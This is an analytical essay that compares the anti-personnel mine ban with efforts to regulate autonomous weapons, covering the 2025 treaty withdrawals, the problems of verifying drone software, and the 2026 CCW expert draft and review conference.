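More than 80% of the world's states joined the mine ban treaty, and its members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) judged that the treaty had almost completely halted the use, production and trade of these weapons, and cited research that even states outside it had largely complied. That judgement is now too favourable, because Russia has laid mines on a large scale in Ukraine since 2022 and Myanmar's army has kept using them. Neither country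 has joined the treaty.

Casualties have risen too. Tollefsen and Evans, two weapons specialists at the ICRC, cite an increase of 22% between 2022 and 2023. Civilians made up 84% of the casualties whose status was known, and more than a third of those were children. Landmine Monitor counted even more casualties in 2024, with 6,279 people killed or injured, about 90% of them civilians. These totals include casualties from other explosives left over from war, and many of the mines date from before the treaty or came from armed groups and states outside it. Mines still hurt mostly civilians, but the totals are a poor measure of whether the treaty's members keep their promises.

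Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. All five had left by February 2026, leaving it with about 160 members. In a joint statement in March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. They wanted their forces free to choose any weapon that might help defend the region. Finland gave similar reasons. Earlier in March 2025, Lithuania had become the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty.

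Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member at war when its six months' notice expires must stay until the war ends. In July 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. American policy has changed with each new president since 2017. The first Trump administration lifted earlier limits on mines. The Biden administration restored the limits outside Korea and later agreed to send mines to Ukraine. In December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered an end to those limits.

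The five governments left the treaty because of Russia, not because anyone had built a mine that recognises civilians. They might have stayed if the treaty had set a threshold that allowed mines that reliably destroy themselves, since they could then have mined their borders without leaving. But that threshold would also have let every other member keep such mines since 1997, and states outside the treaty would have faced less pressure to give up theirs. The 1996 mines protocol still binds the five, with rules on fencing and limits on how many scattered mines may fail to destroy themselves.

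Their departure was also public, because it took parliamentary votes and formal notice, and other governments had time to argue with them. By contrast, an army does not have to tell anyone when it lowers the confidence threshold at which its drones may strike.

### The ICRC's reply on military value

The ICRC's specialists argued that the withdrawing states overestimated what mines could do for them. Marshes, floods and snow can move mines or stop them working, and much of the ground along these borders is already hard to cross. Armies can now watch an area continuously and strike whatever enters it, and modern equipment clears a path through a minefield faster than before. Self-destructing mines are no solution, because an American government review found that they failed significantly more often in the field than in tests.

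Between 1967 and 1971, mines from a barrier minefield that Australian forces had laid in southern Vietnam killed 55 Australian soldiers and wounded about 250, around a tenth of all Australian casualties in the war.

The evidence from Ukraine is weaker. Tollefsen and Evans cite two analyses of the first 1,000 days of the war, one from Russia's defence ministry and one from Norway's defence research institute. Neither contains significant evidence that anti-personnel mines brought a measurable advantage. But such reports rarely separate anti-personnel mines from anti-vehicle ones, so an advantage could hardly have shown up in them even if there was one. The cost comparison is also loose, because it sets an artillery shell full of mines, at about $13,500 in today's money, against a $2,000 surveillance system that can detect attackers but not stop them.

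If the ICRC is right, states give up little by joining the mine ban, because sensors, drones and precise weapons now do what mines once did. Tollefsen and Evans cite an estimate that drones cause 80% of troop casualties in modern conflict. An army would therefore lose more from a ban on autonomous drones than it did from the mine ban, since it would rely on these weapons in place of mines. Tollefsen and Evans also warn that drones can spread fear much as minefields do, so replacing mines with drones may change the form of the suffering without reducing it.

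### Why autonomy is harder to ban than mines

Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with the earlier ones against mines and blinding lasers, and concluded that it had copied them too closely. Unlike a mine, autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and that soldiers can use for some tasks and not others. An autonomous drone may look the same as a remotely piloted one. This makes it hard to draw the clear line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons that earlier campaigns depended on.

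The harm is also harder to show. Mines take off legs and lasers burn eyes, and photographs of mine victims helped turn opinion against mines. An autonomous drone kills with the same explosives as any other drone, so its victims have no characteristic injury. It also has considerable military appeal because it needs fewer people and no radio link, and doesn't have to wait for an operator to respond. Rosert and Sauer recommended shifting the argument from poor discrimination to dignity, and asking for a legal duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category of weapon.

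The ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed to under the CCW in 1995, is the more encouraging precedent, because the United States at first opposed it and later became one of its main supporters. But the United States also insisted on a narrow rule, which covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently and lets armies keep other lasers. A ban on machines that target people would similarly let armies keep autonomous weapons that target tanks and radars, though it would take away much more than the laser ban did.

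Campaigners have answers to some of this. Rosert and Sauer acknowledged that by 2019 campaigners had already begun to ask for a duty of human control, and the ICRC's proposed ban covers how an army uses a system as well as what the system is designed to do. On the visibility of harm, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites autonomous weapons on the battlefield in Ukraine and reports linking military AI to serious harm to civilians in Gaza and Iran. Many of the systems in such reports advise people who then decide whether to strike, so the reports are better evidence about AI in targeting than about autonomous weapons.

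The campaign has also gained support from governments. In 2020 only 30 states parties supported a ban, and Rosert and Sauer saw no influential country willing to lead. Jurist reports that by the November 2026 conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama were leading the push for a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it.

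### The same drone after an update

A drone's autonomy depends on its software, so a software update can change whether the drone complies with a rule, even if its hardware stays the same. The next table shows one drone with four versions of its software.

| What the software does | Under a ban on machines that target people | Under a threshold for such machines |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for an operator to approve each strike | Allowed | Does not apply |
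| Selects tanks by itself | Allowed, within other limits | Does not apply |
| Selects people by itself, in a version that passed its test | Banned | Allowed |
| Selects people by itself, in a newer version that nobody has tested | Banned | Not allowed until it passes |

An army could install any of these overnight. The important change under the ban is from the second row to the third, where the software begins to select people, while under the threshold every new version matters, including one that only corrects a fault.

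The CCW experts dealt with part of this problem in September 2026. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, their chair explained that whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it "is capable of", not on its intended purpose. An army could not escape the definition by calling its drone a reconnaissance aircraft, and probably could not escape it by leaving an installed autonomous mode switched off.

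It is still unclear whether a drone counts as capable when its autonomous software is ready but not installed. If it does, so does nearly every armed drone with a camera and a good enough processor. If it does not, an army can obey the rule in peacetime and install the software on the first day of a war. A state could break a ban on mines in a similar way, but it would first have to make or buy them, which takes time and may be noticed, whereas copying software takes minutes.

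Inspectors would have trouble checking any of this. Turkey put on record at the same meeting that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data, and other governments with arms industries would probably agree. One partial solution is a digital fingerprint, a short code that anyone can compute from a piece of software and that changes if the software is altered. An inspector could compare a drone's fingerprint with that of the version its owner had declared, without reading the program. A match would show that the drone carried the declared software on the day of the inspection, but not what the software does or whether the owner changed it afterward.

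A ban might be easier to check if states agreed to require a circuit that arms the warhead only when it receives a coded message from outside the drone. An inspector could look for that circuit, much as an inspector can count the submunitions in a shell, but could not confirm by examining components that a classifier mistakes only 1 civilian in 2,000 for a fighter. However, the army could not use its drones whenever the enemy jammed the link. And the message could come from another computer instead of a person.

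Evidence from the battlefield would also be ambiguous. If drones kept hitting soldiers where no radio signal could get through, the soldiers' government might suspect that the drones were choosing their own targets. The operators could reply that they had steered the drones through fibre-optic cables, or had picked each target before losing the signal. Neither practice would make the strikes autonomous under the usual definition.

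For now, the proposed rules leave checking to each state. The CCW GGE LAWS draft of December 2025 provides for no outside inspection. It advises governments to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, and encourages them to voluntarily share information about their review practices.

### What the experts' text contains

The December draft contains no performance standard, neither a maximum rate of wrongful strikes nor a comparison with human soldiers. It would prohibit inherently indiscriminate systems and any use whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Under the draft, armies should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes. They should also test their systems, including in realistic simulations, so that people understand what the systems can and cannot do, but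 the draft does not specify what test result would be good enough.

This is closest to the view that lawyers should judge each use of a machine rather than the machine itself. A drone with a poor classifier could comply if its commander used it only where its effects were predictable. The draft also lacks the ban on targeting people that the ICRC wants. It does advise armies to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting "military objects". Taken literally, that phrase might rule out people as targets, but the ICRC evidently did not think it was enough.

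The text became weaker before the experts adopted their report on 4 September. The chair removed a paragraph on manufacture and related matters, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another machine-made transcript. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair thought "should" might dilute states' existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The deletion matters for verification because inspectors can visit a factory more easily than a battlefield.

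When the chair presented the final report a week later, he listed human control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability among its main subjects. He did not mention a required level of performance. At the same meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still described the text as a sufficient basis for negotiations. By then, more than 70 states had endorsed the experts' work as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

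### The November 2026 conference

When the review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Russia used a dispute over observers' rights to hold up the agenda. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how that proposal was weakened over the last two days. The "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

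The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument by consensus, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) summarises a working paper of 4 November in which the United States had set out its objections. The United States proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument, arguing that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that nobody has shown them to be inherently indiscriminate. It also argued that autonomy, used appropriately, can reduce the danger to civilians. It added that states could update non-binding rules faster as technology changed, and would avoid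 creating a separate body of law for those that ratified a treaty.

The point about updating has some force against a numerical threshold, which would need regular revision, but much less against a ban on targeting people, which would not depend on how good the machines were. The objection to separate bodies of law would also apply to almost every weapons treaty, including the mine ban. The claim that autonomy protects civilians is also the argument for a comparative threshold, but the United States proposed no comparison or other test that a machine would have to pass.

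Russia also holds that existing law is enough, and told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions. It accepts that humans must control these weapons but would let each state decide how. It wants the discussion to stay in the CCW, where it can block any decision. Turkey also opposes a binding instrument. China supports developing rules further within the CCW, by consensus.

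Supporters of a treaty have other routes. Stop Killer Robots notes that 65 of the CCW's 128 parties, a majority, could call a negotiating conference under Article 8 of the convention. Rosert and Sauer point out that the CCW works by consensus out of custom rather than strict requirement, and they recommend that supporters press for majority votes. Supporters could also negotiate outside the CCW, as the mine campaign did. On Stop Killer Robots' figures, any of these routes could produce a treaty, though probably without Russia or the United States.

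The mine ban worked fairly well without them for many years. Its members could give up mines without weakening their militaries much, and most of them did not expect an invasion. Estonia and Poland have now left it over a weapon that the ICRC considers obsolete, and they would have more reason to leave a ban on drones that still work when the enemy jams radio signals. A ban only on machines that target people would restrict them less, since they could still send autonomous drones against tanks and artillery. Whether they would accept it depends partly on how many of the attackers they expect to come on foot.
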